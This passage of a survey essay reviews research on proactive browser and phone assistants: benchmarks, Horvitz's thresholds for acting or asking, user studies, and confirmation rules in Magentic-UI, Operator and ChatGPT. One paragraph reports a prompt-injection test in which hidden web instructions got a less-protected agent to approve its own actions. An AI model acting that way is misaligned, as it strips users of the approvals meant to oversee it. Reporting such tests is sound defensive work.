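In that test, the agent's proposals could not change what the user did next. Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Proactive Agent Research Environment* that a fair test needs a user who reacts. In their environment, PARE, a language model plays the owner of a simulated phone with nine everyday apps, including email, a calendar, shopping and taxis.

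Each app is a *finite state machine*, a fixed set of screens with certain actions available on each. To send a message, the simulated user has to open the app, find the conversation, open it and then send the message. The assistant can do the same with direct commands. The user's extra steps give the assistant a realistic sequence of small actions to observe.

In every turn, the simulated user acts first. The assistant sees the action and the full text of any notification. It can look things up but not change anything, and then it either waits or proposes a task. If the user accepts, the assistant gets control of all the apps and does the task. In the paper's opening example, a user has a half-finished shopping list and a roommate texts that they are out of soap, so the assistant adds soap to the list.

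The benchmark has 143 tasks, which a language model drafted and the researchers checked. Each model attempted every task four times, with GPT-5-mini as the user and a limit of ten turns.

| Assistant | Average success | Succeeded all four times | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 16.1% | 19.1% | 67.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.0% | 18.2% | 12.8% | 78.2% |
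| GPT-5 | 37.4% | 17.5% | 28.1% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.1% | 11.9% | 16.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 18.5% | 6.3% | 20.5% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 58.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0% | 0.7% | 14.2% | 17.6% |

Claude and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded equally often, but Claude interrupted less. The user accepted 64% of the small Qwen model's proposals, but the model completed under a fifth of the tasks. It often inferred a plausible goal and then failed to carry it out.

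Proposals could also come too early. In 18% of cases, the user gathered more information instead of accepting or rejecting Claude's proposal, for instance by opening the email the proposal was about. For Gemma, this happened in 75% of cases.

The choice of simulated user has a large effect on these numbers. On a subset of 50 tasks, the researchers replaced GPT-5-mini with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the simulated user, which was much stricter. Acceptance of the same Claude assistant's proposals fell from 79.8% to 49.5%, and its success rate fell from 45.5% to 26.0%. Nathani and colleagues report that the ranking of assistants stayed the same across users. The same assistant did rank first for acceptance each time, but the ranking by success rate changed. Gemini 3 Flash was well behind Claude with one simulated user and well ahead with another.

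The 42% figure doesn't estimate how often a real person would get useful help, because the simulated users don't get tired or annoyed and don't differ in how much they trust the assistant. All seven assistants also run on models from 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably do better.

### Other tests from 2026

PARE describes the user's actions to the assistant in text, whereas Chai and colleagues' benchmark uses screenshots. It has 100 recordings from phones and desktops, averaging about 32 screenshots each, and the model has to list what the user is likely to want next. Some recordings contain no goal, and the score penalizes suggestions on those. The best model, Seed-1.8, scored 28 out of 100, and people scored 90.

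The gap between GPT-5.2 and people comes mostly from incorrect suggestions. GPT-5.2 found 85% of the goals, nearly as many as people did, but only 51% of its suggestions were correct, compared with 99% for people. Removing idle scrolling and random browsing from the recordings raised GPT-5.2's share of correct suggestions to 92%. A goal counts as correct if at least two of three annotators inferred it from the same screenshots, so the test measures agreement with human observers, who could be wrong about the user.

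GUIDE has better reference answers because its users said what they were doing. Yang and colleagues recorded 67.5 hours of novices thinking aloud as they worked in programs such as Photoshop and Excel, then gave models the video without the sound. Claude 4.5 Sonnet picked the user's immediate aim from four options 71% of the time, but it recognized only 9% of the moments when the user needed help. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized 78%. So not all of these models offer too much help, and some, in some settings, offer far too little.

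Yan and colleagues measured how much wrong guesses about the user's goal reduce task completion. Their system completed 22.7% of tasks when it had to predict the goal before carrying it out, and 47.6% when they gave it the true goal. Knowing the true goal roughly doubled its success rate, but it still failed more than half the time. The models were small, so a leading agent would presumably fail less often when carrying out a known goal.

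The most encouraging recent result concerns details missing from a stated goal. *MemU-Bench* (November 2026) has 118 vague phone tasks that an agent can only do efficiently if it knows what the user did before. With an organized memory of that history, GPT-5.5's score rose from 15.7% to 66.9%, on a measure that also rewards taking fewer steps. Memory can make an agent useful without requiring it to detect a hidden goal, for example by recalling which oat milk the user chose last time.

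### Showing the agent what to do

Users can also convey their intent by demonstrating a task. *ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) presents a Chrome extension that turns one recorded example into a workflow the user can rerun.

In the ALLOY paper's example, Alice is comparing phones. She searches for the iPhone 17 Pro, opens Apple's site for the specifications and price, and then looks for reviews on Reddit. ALLOY logs her clicks, typing and page visits, along with labels from the page's code, and filters out actions that carry little information. One model extracts her goals and constraints from the log, while another identifies the main phases of the work. A third combines the two into a diagram. Each box in the diagram is a subtask, such as gathering specifications, and has written instructions for its own browser agent. Alice can add, delete, reconnect or reword the boxes before she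 runs the workflow.

To reuse the recording, the user types that she wants a Huawei phone instead of an iPhone. One model replaces the iPhone-specific details with placeholders, and another fills them in for the new phone. With a recording like this, the three-second grocery request could be enough.

In a study of ALLOY, twelve people aged 20 to 24 each did three tasks: one with ALLOY, one by building a workflow by hand, and one by prompting a single agent. ALLOY's first result satisfied the user in 9 of 12 cases, compared with 10 for manual workflows and 7 for prompting. On the two harder tasks, users rated their experience 6.1 out of 7 with ALLOY and 4.0 with prompting. All 12 adapted their recorded workflow to a similar task within two attempts.

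Li and colleagues conclude that demonstration helps most with complex tasks. The ratings support this, but the success rates on first attempts do not. Prompting did badly only on the easiest task, a social media post, where it satisfied one of four users. On the two harder tasks combined, prompting succeeded in 6 of 8 cases and ALLOY in 5 of 8. With four people per task and method, neither pattern is reliable.

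One participant started with only a "rough, general sense" of the task and worked out the rest while doing it. Recording addresses the gulf of envisioning in this way, since the website prompts the user for each decision. The user has to do the whole task once, so recording makes sense for a weekly order but not for a one-off purchase. ALLOY also learns how the user does a task but not when they want it done, so the user still has to start each run.

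### How far the claim still holds

Chrome's auto browse waits for a request, but some assistants act without one. Chai and colleagues point to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that users run on their own machines. It keeps a memory between sessions and works in the background, managing calendars, summarizing messages and running scheduled tasks using past context. However, a scheduled summary doesn't require the software to infer a goal, because the schedule already supplies one.

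The standard browser agent therefore lacks intent detection, in the sense of noticing an unstated goal, although the models can do it. GPT-5.2 found most of the goals in a cluttered recording. Its main failing was reporting goals that weren't there.

### Watching users without spying on them

A browser assistant that infers goals has to see what the user sees, including bank balances, medical searches and private messages. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ALLOY's recordings can contain passwords. Other people lose privacy too, such as the roommate who texted about soap and did not agree to have an assistant read the message.

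The oldest safeguard is to keep observation on the user's device. Letizia ran on the user's own computer, while two similar agents of the time ran on servers. Nathani and colleagues think proactive assistants should also keep observation on the device, but the three models in their test small enough for a phone succeeded in 3% to 18.5% of tasks. They suggest using a small model on the device to monitor the user and a large one in the cloud to take over only after the user accepts a proposal. This looks promising because Qwen's proposals were much better than its execution, but the researchers haven't tested the combination.

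An assistant can also observe less. PARE's assistants receive a list of actions instead of everything on the screen, and Li and colleagues suggest removing sensitive fields from recordings. ALLOY's users opt in by choosing to demonstrate a particular task. Meaningful consent to constant observation is harder to get, because people don't know what they will be looking at next month.

Limits on retention reduce the accuracy of the assistant's guesses more directly, because good guesses depend on history. But an assistant doesn't have to keep all of it. Chai and colleagues' system deletes goals that the user has finished or abandoned. They did this to improve accuracy, but it also leaves less data to leak. In the Wednesday example, the assistant needed only three numbers from the past 20 weeks (12, 4 and 4), and it could have deleted all the page records used to calculate them.

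## Deciding whether to offer help unasked

When the Wednesday shopper opened the curry recipe, the assistant's estimates were 43% for the usual order and 43% for the recipe. It could have started filling a basket, asked the shopper what they wanted, or stayed quiet. The best choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much trouble a wrong guess would cause the shopper.

### Horvitz's principles

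In the 1990s, some interface researchers wanted software agents that act for the user, while others wanted better tools for people to operate by hand. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research argued for combining the two and listed 12 principles for doing so.

Automation has to offer real value over doing the job by hand. Because the agent is uncertain about what the user wants, it should weigh the expected benefits and drawbacks before acting, ask a question when the answer is worth interrupting the user for, and do less when it is less sure. It should also consider what the user is concentrating on and wait for a better moment to offer help.

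An agent that guesses will sometimes guess wrong, so Horvitz wanted users to be able to start it, dismiss it and correct its results easily, and wanted wrong guesses to cause them little trouble. Under his remaining principles, the agent should be polite, remember recent exchanges and keep learning from what the user does.

Horvitz tried these ideas in LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked whether they wanted an appointment, or opened the calendar with the details filled in. If it couldn't work out the day, it showed the whole week instead of picking one.

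### The threshold for acting

Let $p$ be the probability that the user has the goal $G$. The agent can act ($A$) or do nothing ($N$), and each choice has a utility, or value to the user, that depends on whether the goal is there. For example, $u(A,\neg G)$ is the utility of an action the user didn't want. The expected utilities are:

$$EU(A) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

$$EU(N) = p\,u(N,G) + (1-p)\,u(N,\neg G)$$

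Setting them equal and solving for $p$ gives the threshold above which the agent should act:

$$p^* = \frac{u(N,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)}{[u(N,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)] + [u(A,G) - u(N,G)]}$$

Compared with staying quiet, an unwanted action does some harm and a wanted one brings some benefit. The agent should act when the probability that the user wants the action is higher than the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the benefit. If the harm and benefit are equal, this threshold is 50%.

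Horvitz then added asking as a third option. Here is an example with invented utilities:

| Option | Goal present | Goal absent | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8*p* |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.1*p* |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 | 1 − 0.6*p* |

Without the option to ask, the agent should act when *p* is above 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.57. Asking is the second-best option in both columns, which makes it attractive when the agent is unsure. Doing nothing and asking are equally good when 1 − 0.6*p* = 0.7 + 0.1*p*, so *p* = 0.43. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.7 + 0.1*p* = 0.2 + 0.8*p*, so *p* = 0.71. The agent should do nothing below 0.43, ask between 0.43 and 0.71, and act above 0.71.

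These limits move with the situation:

| Situation | Change in utility | Ask from | Act from |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | – | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| A mistake is costly | Unwanted action falls to −2 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| The user is concentrating | Unwanted question falls to 0.5, unwanted action to 0 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| The user is in a hurry | Doing nothing when the user needs help falls to 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.71 |

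When a mistake would be more harmful, the agent should ask first over a wider range of probabilities. The lower limit of that range stays the same, because asking a question doesn't risk that harm. But questions also burden the user. If the utility of asking were 0.1 lower, asking would not be the best option at any probability.

Suppose the grocery assistant uses the first row of limits, and acting means filling the basket with the usual order. When the shopper opens the site, the probability that they want the usual order is 60%, so the assistant should ask. After they look at last week's order, the probability is 75%, so the assistant should fill the basket. If acting also included paying, the limits in the second row would apply, and the assistant should still ask at 75%.

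One click later, the shopper opens the recipe and the probability drops to 43%, so the assistant would have filled the basket too soon. The rule compares acting now with not acting, and leaves out waiting for one more click. Horvitz handled timing separately in LookOut, which based the delay before its offer on message length because users spent longer on long emails before they wanted the calendar.

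LookOut had default utilities, which users could change. Users could also set the two limits directly. Horvitz pointed out that designers can also choose limits by judgment, without calculating utilities.

### Two designs for browsing

*Facilitating Proactive and Reactive Guidance for Decision Making on the Web* (Huang and Narechania, 2026) describes WebSeek, a browser extension for decisions that involve comparing data, such as which camera to buy. Users click items on a web page to copy them into a table. They can then sort, merge or chart their tables by hand or by asking in a chat.

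WebSeek also makes suggestions unasked. Small ones appear where the user is working. If someone copies two cameras from a shop's page, WebSeek fills in the next few rows in green, and the user can press Tab to accept them. Larger suggestions, such as merging the tables from two shops, appear in a side panel after the user has been idle for five seconds. Each of these lists its steps, so the user can see, for example, that WebSeek will convert the currencies before it merges the prices.

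Huang and Narechania chose these triggers by judgment, and WebSeek doesn't calculate expected utilities, but the design still fits the formula. Waiting for a second copied item makes the guess more likely to be right, and WebSeek drops an in-place suggestion if the user keeps typing, so a wrong one does little harm.

Fifteen students used WebSeek, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check a claim that a country's wealth predicts its Olympic success better than its population does, and to choose a computer monitor on a budget. Everyone finished, and 12 of the 15 reached the right conclusion about the Olympics. The students rated their sense of control at 5.8 out of 7 for the Olympics task and 5.5 for the monitor task. Because everyone used WebSeek for both tasks, we can't tell from the study whether they were faster or more accurate than they would have been with an ordinary browser.

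The students used in-place suggestions in 82.8% of sessions and rated them 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness. They used side-panel suggestions in 13.8% of sessions and rated them 3.4. Some said looking over at the panel took too much effort, and others already had a plan or found the suggestions trivial. A few liked the panel when they didn't know what to do next. The two kinds of suggestion differed in size, position and trigger, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

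Even with all this help available, the students spent 67.1% of their time working by hand. They spent some of the remaining time waiting, and most of them deliberately stopped to wait for in-place suggestions. In a separate test with a simulated user, these suggestions took between 11 and 19 seconds on average, depending on the difficulty of the task. In that test, 97.2% of suggestions were accurate in the sense that the change matched its description, but a user might not have wanted the change.

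Yun and Jang (2025), in *Interaction-Driven Browsing*, propose that the agent work in short bursts, with suggestions and feedback in between. In their example, Alice types "Buy milk for me." The model asks which shops to use, what kind of milk she prefers and what matters most. The agent searches Amazon, and the model shows the results and offers to search Walmart too. After each burst, she can send the agent to find more options or have it compare the ones it has found.

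Yun and Jang's framework is conceptual. They illustrate it with two hypothetical cases but did not build the system or test it with users. The system would still need a typed goal to start.

In the milk example, Alice has to reply five times to buy one carton. At five seconds per reply, that takes as long as typing the 17-word grocery request. The approach looks better suited to Yun and Jang's other case, an investor researching the browser market, because each round of results could change what the investor wants to know.

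### Evidence from programming and data analysis

Most studies that compare unasked help with help on request come from programming, which is probably a more favorable setting for unasked help than browsing. A programming assistant can read everything the user has written, and a crash is a clearer sign that the user may want help than browsing usually provides.

*Need Help?* (2024) reports an experiment in which 65 students programmed for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions. All the assistants used GPT-4o. The basic proactive version waited at least 20 seconds between suggestions and raised the share of tests that the students' code passed by 18%. A version that could also preview its edits raised it by 12.1%. A third version, which waited 5 seconds and showed more suggestions at once, raised it by 11.6%.

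The persistent version helped about as much as the version with previews, but people liked it far less. Only 47% preferred it to the ordinary chat, compared with 80% for the version with previews and 90% for the basic version. A company that measured only completed work would miss this difference.

Unlike the ordinary chat, the proactive versions could see the students' code. Some of the improvement probably came from that access, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of offering help unasked.

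*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) found no improvement in speed when an AI offered programming help unasked. Eighteen students each wrote three small programs with GPT-4. For one program, the AI helped only on request. For the other two, it also stepped in by itself, and for one of those it had a visible cursor and showed what it was doing.

| | On request only | Proactive, no cursor | Proactive, visible cursor |
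|---|---|---|---|
| Felt disruption (1–7) | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Awareness of the AI's actions (1–7) | 6.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Time to take in each response | 34.5 s | 19.8 s | 18.7 s |

The students took in each response faster when the AI was proactive, but the time they needed for the task, just under 17 minutes on average, did not differ significantly between versions. The visible cursor seems to have made the AI less disruptive, although the difference between the two proactive versions was not statistically significant.

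The results on control are mixed. Survey responses about control did not differ significantly between versions. In the interviews, six students worried about relying on the AI too much and losing control, while four said they could still steer the work. One student said that the more proactive the AI was, the less the code felt like their own.

A study of data analysis had a more favorable result. In *Proactive VA*, Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave ten people 15 minutes to find public safety incidents in a large set of messages. An assistant running on DeepSeek-V3 offered help when they seemed stuck. The participants reported about four incidents each, and 95% of what they reported was correct. In an earlier study without the assistant, ten people reported about two each, and 78% were correct. But Zhao and colleagues didn't assign people to the two groups at random, so differences between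 the groups may explain some of the improvement.

### False alarms

Users seldom need help, so most moments are bad times to offer it. Suppose an assistant considers 200 moments in an evening and the user would welcome help at 10 of them. If it recognizes 9 of those and wrongly offers help at 10% of the other 190, it makes 9 good offers and 19 bad ones. This helps explain why about half of GPT-5.2's suggestions were wrong even though it found most users' goals in cluttered recordings.

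The developer of an assistant can try to keep it from offering help at bad moments by predicting whether the user would accept. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a small model trained to make this prediction for code suggestions. It used signs such as the programmer's typing speed, pauses and recent undos, without reading the code. When the predicted chance of acceptance was very low, the editor didn't request a suggestion.

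Programmers accepted 18.4% of suggestions before the filter and 34.2% with it, while requests fell by about 35%. The filter can't explain the whole increase in acceptance. Even if it had removed 35 of every 100 suggestions, and programmers would have rejected all 35, acceptance would have risen only to 28%. Something else probably changed too, such as who was using the tool or what they used it for. Only nine developers used it regularly.

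A high acceptance rate can also hide missed opportunities. An assistant that offers help only once a month, when it is certain, would have an excellent rate but be nearly useless. Horvitz's formula accounts for this by including the harm of doing nothing when the user needs help.

### Interruptions

A wrong offer can waste much more time than it takes to dismiss. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption during a bug fix, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security.

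The threshold formula also works with seconds in place of utilities. Suppose a correct offer saves the user 22 seconds of typing and a wrong one takes 3 seconds to dismiss. The assistant should then make the offer when its confidence is above 3 / (3 + 22) = 12%. If a wrong offer instead disrupts the user's concentration for ten minutes, the threshold rises to 96%. A wrong offer is probably closer to a 3-second interruption for someone reordering groceries, but it may be closer to a ten-minute one for someone comparing mortgages.

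Designers try to reduce this disruption by waiting for a natural break. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day study of 15 professional programmers using an assistant that JetBrains had added to its code editor. The programmers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that appeared after they had committed their code (saved a finished piece of work to the project's history). They dismissed 62% of the suggestions that appeared just after they had declined an AI edit.

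Timing may not be the whole explanation, since someone who has just turned down the AI's edit may not want more of its ideas at any time. But *Assistance or Disruption?* also found that many breaks in the work were good times to offer help. Students engaged with 67% of the offers made after they ran their program and 73% of those made after they pasted in several lines. A browser assistant could wait until the user has finished an order or closed a group of tabs, though none of these studies tested that.

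Pauses are harder to interpret. In the same study, the AI offered help after 30 seconds of inactivity, but students said they were often thinking hard at that point and would rather ask for help themselves. Zhao and colleagues' assistant combined pauses with other signs of trouble, such as switching a filter on and off, and its users rarely found it intrusive.

A quieter display can also protect users' attention, but they may miss its suggestions. One WebSeek participant said they never checked the side panel while absorbed in their work. They suggested a small bubble next to the workspace to announce new suggestions, which would bring back some of the interruption.

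Users can also decide how much help they want. Zhao and colleagues gave people a slider for how long the assistant waited before offering help. Six of the ten participants shortened the wait from three seconds to one, and one of them later changed it back after settling on a clearer strategy. People may want more help when a task is new and less once they know what they are doing, so the same setting is unlikely to keep suiting a person as they learn.

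### Steering the user's choices

Unasked suggestions can also influence what people want. In Huang and Narechania's example, someone names a new WebSeek workspace "Buying a camera" and immediately gets links to Amazon and eBay. The links are convenient, but a user who follows them may never look at a specialist camera shop. A browser maker that earned a commission from certain shops would have a reason to suggest those first.

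Horvitz's rule doesn't account for offers that create the user's goal, because it assumes the user either has the goal or doesn't before the offer arrives. LookOut learned from which emails led people to open the calendar. An assistant that learned from accepted offers in a similar way could hide the problem, because it would treat every acceptance as a correct guess, even when the offer gave the user the idea.

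None of the studies described here measured whether suggestions changed people's choices, so the evidence is participants' remarks. One student in *Assistance or Disruption?* feared that a very proactive AI would push programmers toward "whatever is the most common choice". A few WebSeek participants read a suggestion in the side panel and then did the same or something similar by hand. The log didn't record these as accepted suggestions, so suggestions may have influenced people more than the 13.8% figure implies.

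Designers usually leave the decision to the user. WebSeek shows the steps of each larger suggestion and does nothing until the user accepts it. This may be enough for people who know what they want. One participant, who cared most about price when choosing a monitor, complained that the AI would never understand this and was skeptical of its suggestions. Someone who is still working out what to wear to a formal event has fewer preferences to judge a suggestion by. Researchers could test whether suggestions sway such people by randomly varying which outfit the assistant suggests first and recording what they buy.

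## Sharing control through plans, takeovers and approvals

Suppose the Wednesday shopper accepts the assistant's offer to reorder the groceries. The assistant now has a goal, but the shopper hasn't told it which oat milk to substitute or when they will be home. A developer can give the shopper chances to settle these details before, during and after the run.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research that gives users five ways to share control with the agent. They can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser, approve or block actions, check the final answer, and save a plan for reuse.

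### The team behind Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI shows a chat next to a live view of the agent's browser. It runs several agents, most of them language models with their own instructions and tools. WebSurfer operates the browser, Coder writes and runs programs, and FileSurfer handles files. The Orchestrator, the lead agent, plans the work and assigns the steps. The software treats the user as another member of the team, so the Orchestrator can assign steps to the user too.

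A plan is a list of steps, each with a title, some details and the name of the agent responsible. Once the user accepts the plan, the Orchestrator repeats this routine:

1. It checks whether the plan still works. If not, it writes a new one and asks the user to approve it.
2. It checks whether the current step is complete. If so, it moves to the next step, or writes the final answer if none are left.
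3. It sends the next instruction to one of the agents.

The Orchestrator is instructed to try the other agents before asking the user for help. Mozannar and colleagues had no data on when an interruption is worthwhile, so they chose this rule after using the system informally.

### Editing the plan

If a request is unclear, the Orchestrator first asks a question. It then shows the plan, and the user can reword, add, delete or reorder steps, or describe a change in the chat. The agents don't start until the user accepts. For the groceries, a plan might look like this:

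1. Open the last order and put everything in the basket.
2. Replace anything out of stock with a similar item.
3. Choose a delivery slot on Thursday and check out.

A shopper who reads the plan's third step may remember that they are out on Thursday morning and add "evening". Like a checkout page, the plan is a good way to bring out preferences that users know but didn't mention. It also lets them add what they know about the task. In an example from the Magentic-UI paper, someone asks for a Surface laptop charger and the agent plans to look on Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger can change that step.

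Twelve people with some experience of agents each tried the Magentic-UI prototype for an hour. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and comparing aquarium ticket prices. Seven edited plans to add preferences, and one found this easier than writing a plan from scratch. On average, they rated the prototype 75 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, though only five wanted to use it frequently. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it whether the controls saved time or prevented mistakes.

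A plan covers only the decisions that someone foresees. In three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues used, the median plan had two steps, which leaves most choices to the agent. WebSurfer can take several actions within one step and recover from errors without going back to the Orchestrator. Mozannar and colleagues often saw it do more than the step described.

A shopper who approves "Choose a delivery slot on Thursday" hasn't approved a particular Thursday, so the plan still looks correct if the agent picks the wrong week. Something similar happened in the study when a participant asked for weekend prices and the agent chose Monday's.

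A more detailed plan would show more of these choices, but it would take longer to read, and five participants already found the plans wordy or the steps overloaded. Magentic-UI's plans also can't branch. A user could presumably write "if the oat milk is out of stock, leave it out" into a step, but only if they thought of it beforehand.

### Pausing and taking over the browser

The user can take control at any point by pressing a pause button or clicking inside the agent's browser. They can then choose a delivery slot or complete a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to block automated software. Afterwards, they tell the agent what they changed, and it carries on.

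Taking over helps when users find it hard to put what they want into words. A shopper who wants "the thicker one" can click on it, so the agent doesn't have to work out which carton they mean. Someone choosing a suit can browse for a while and hand the browser back once they know what they like. One participant took over out of curiosity, to look up something related to the task.

The drawback is that users have to notice a problem before they can fix it. Four participants wanted to return to a completed step, change it and rerun the task from there, especially when an error had happened while they weren't watching. Others found that the agent didn't properly adopt their changes. One complained that the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do".

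In *CowPilot*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much takeovers can help. CowPilot is a Chrome extension in which a person and an agent take turns. Before each of its actions, the agent highlights the part of the page it is about to use and explains why. The action goes ahead unless the person pauses or rejects it within five seconds.

When the person steps in, CowPilot records their clicks and typing, and a language model turns the recording into a short list of actions. The agent gets this list when it resumes. In one example, the agent couldn't find a forum called "space", so the person opened it, and the agent then found the right post and its comments.

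Three of the researchers acted as users on 27 tasks from WebArena, covering five shopping, social and technical websites. They compared shared control with an agent working alone and a person working alone.

| Who did the task | Tasks completed | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 89% | – | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | – |
| GPT-4o and a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
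| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B and a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |

With GPT-4o, the person performed 15.2% of the steps, and the pair completed about twice as many tasks as the agent did alone. The pair's advantage over a person working alone is much less certain, since the difference of six percentage points is fewer than two tasks out of 27. The users had also built the system, so they probably knew how to use it well, and Huq and colleagues acknowledge that the order in which users tried the agent's two modes may have affected the results.

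The 15.2% includes only actions, but CowPilot also needs someone to watch the entire run. If that person lets every suggestion wait the full five seconds, the agent's 6.4 steps add 32 seconds of waiting, which is more than half the time the shopper would need to reorder the groceries by hand.

The agent also took the final step itself in only 52% of tasks, barely more than the 48% it completed alone. In most of the other successful runs, the person presumably finished the task. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and a leading agent from late 2026 would need human help less often, so the person would do even less but would still have to watch.

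### What the simulated user knew

Mozannar and colleagues also tested Magentic-UI with a language model playing the user. They used 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions with short, checkable answers. One requires computing the final check digit that a database ID would have if it were a book's ISBN.

The simulated user could comment on the plan and help when the agents asked. If the agents ended without an answer, the simulated user gave its own. All the agents ran on GPT-4o.

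| Simulated user | Correct answers | Tasks in which the agents asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | – |
| A stronger model, o4-mini | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o with a human-written solution plan | 51.9% | 10% |

GAIA includes a plan for solving each question, and the plan often contains the answer. The simulated user in the last row had this plan, but the agents didn't. Mozannar and colleagues instructed the simulated user to guide the agents without revealing the answer, but it revealed the answer in 6% of the tasks for which the agents produced one. In 18% of all tasks, the agents produced no answer and the simulated user answered for them.

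These details make the improvement look less impressive. The rise from 30.3% to 51.9% is about 35 more correct answers, and the simulated user answered about 29 questions itself. Mozannar and colleagues don't report how many of those 29 answers were correct. If most were, the agents improved only slightly. The 10% figure also understates the user's role, because it excludes the answers it gave itself and any comments on the plans.

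The result with o4-mini as the simulated user is a fairer test, because that user had no private information. But when Magentic-UI's agents ran on o4-mini without a user, they scored 42.5% on a different set of GAIA questions. A smarter user may therefore have helped about as much as a smarter agent would have.

Mozannar and colleagues consider their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real person can step in at any time, not only when asked. That is a fair point, but real users seldom have a written solution in front of them. GAIA questions also have one correct answer regardless of anyone's taste, so the test doesn't measure how well these controls bring out preferences. A grocery shopper, by contrast, knows which milk they like but may not know how to use the site.

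### Approving an action

Magentic-UI decides in two stages whether an action needs the user's approval. First, it looks up the label the developers gave that type of action. Scrolling is labeled as never irreversible, so the agent does it without asking. Uploading a file is labeled as always irreversible, so the user has to approve it. Clicking a button might open a menu or place an order, so Magentic-UI passes the click to the second stage.

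There, a separate language model looks at the proposed action and what has happened so far. It considers four questions:

- Could the action affect someone's safety or security?
- Would it be hard or impossible to undo?
- Would it affect data, privacy or an important part of the system?
- Could it have a significant effect on other people or organizations?

If any answer is yes, the user has to approve the action. The model's instructions require approval for sending an email, submitting a form or making a purchase, but not for an ordinary web search. When unsure, the model should ask for approval.

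This rule works well for the payment but less well for the choice of milk. The agent may put the cheaper substitute in the basket without asking, even though it is guessing, because that step is easy to undo. By the time the agent asks for approval to buy, it has made all the choices the shopper cares about, and the shopper has to find any mistake in the finished basket.

The request then offers only two replies, approve or reject. A rejection stops the order without indicating whether the problem was the milk, the delivery slot or the price. The shopper can still pause the agent and explain, but that takes an extra step. Four of the 12 participants asked for a third option in these requests. Five wanted the agent to ask more clarifying questions when a task left out details. One suggested that an agent looking for restaurants should ask about the budget and whether the user is vegan.

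Participants disagreed about how many approvals they wanted. Half thought adding an item to a shopping cart shouldn't need one, while two preferred some extra approval requests to be safe. Three found it excessive to have to approve a new plan after they had asked for the change.

Approvals also protect users from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 adversarial scenarios, and none succeeded against the standard version of Magentic-UI, which also isolates the agents from the user's files and accounts. When they switched these protections off in an experimental version, hidden instructions could get the agent to log in to Magentic-UI's own interface and approve its own actions, which makes approvals of little use.

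### Approvals in current products

Many of the approval rules in OpenAI's browser agents go back to Operator. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report for that agent, describes three protections:

- **Confirmations.** Operator asks before it completes an action with outside effects, such as a purchase, an email or a deletion.
- **Watch mode.** On sensitive sites such as email services, Operator pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page.
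- **Refusals.** Operator declines some high-risk tasks altogether, including banking transactions and stock trades.

OpenAI first gave the model 100 typical requests without these protections. It made 13 errors, eight of which a user could have reversed within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person, the wrong item in a food order, and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

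The medication reminder shows why the content of a confirmation matters. A plan to "set a reminder" would have given the user no reason to object. They could catch the mistake if the confirmation displayed the date, but probably wouldn't if it only asked whether to save the reminder. In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator asks whether to delete all the emails under a certain label but doesn't mention how many there are, so the user has to check the page.

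OpenAI tested confirmations on 607 tasks and found that Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the time when it should have. Its successor did so 91.0% of the time, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), although OpenAI considers that figure an underestimate. The successor asked before 100% of financial transactions and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. These rates don't measure how often users overlook an error, such as a wrong date, when asked to confirm.

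In July 2026, ChatGPT's cloud browser could not sign in to websites or make payments. On August 25, OpenAI extended it to some sites that require an account. OpenAI promised in its *ChatGPT release notes* that ChatGPT would "always ask for confirmation before consequential actions", such as completing a reservation or payment.

OpenAI's current help page, *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, is more cautious, describing ChatGPT as "designed to" ask before actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or account commitment. The request appears in the chat. An earlier edition of the page, from July 2026, told users to check the website and recipient, the item or date, the price, and the action itself before confirming.

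ChatGPT also asks by default before it opens a new website. Users can let it approve sites that seem safe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Permission to visit a shop doesn't include permission to buy anything there.

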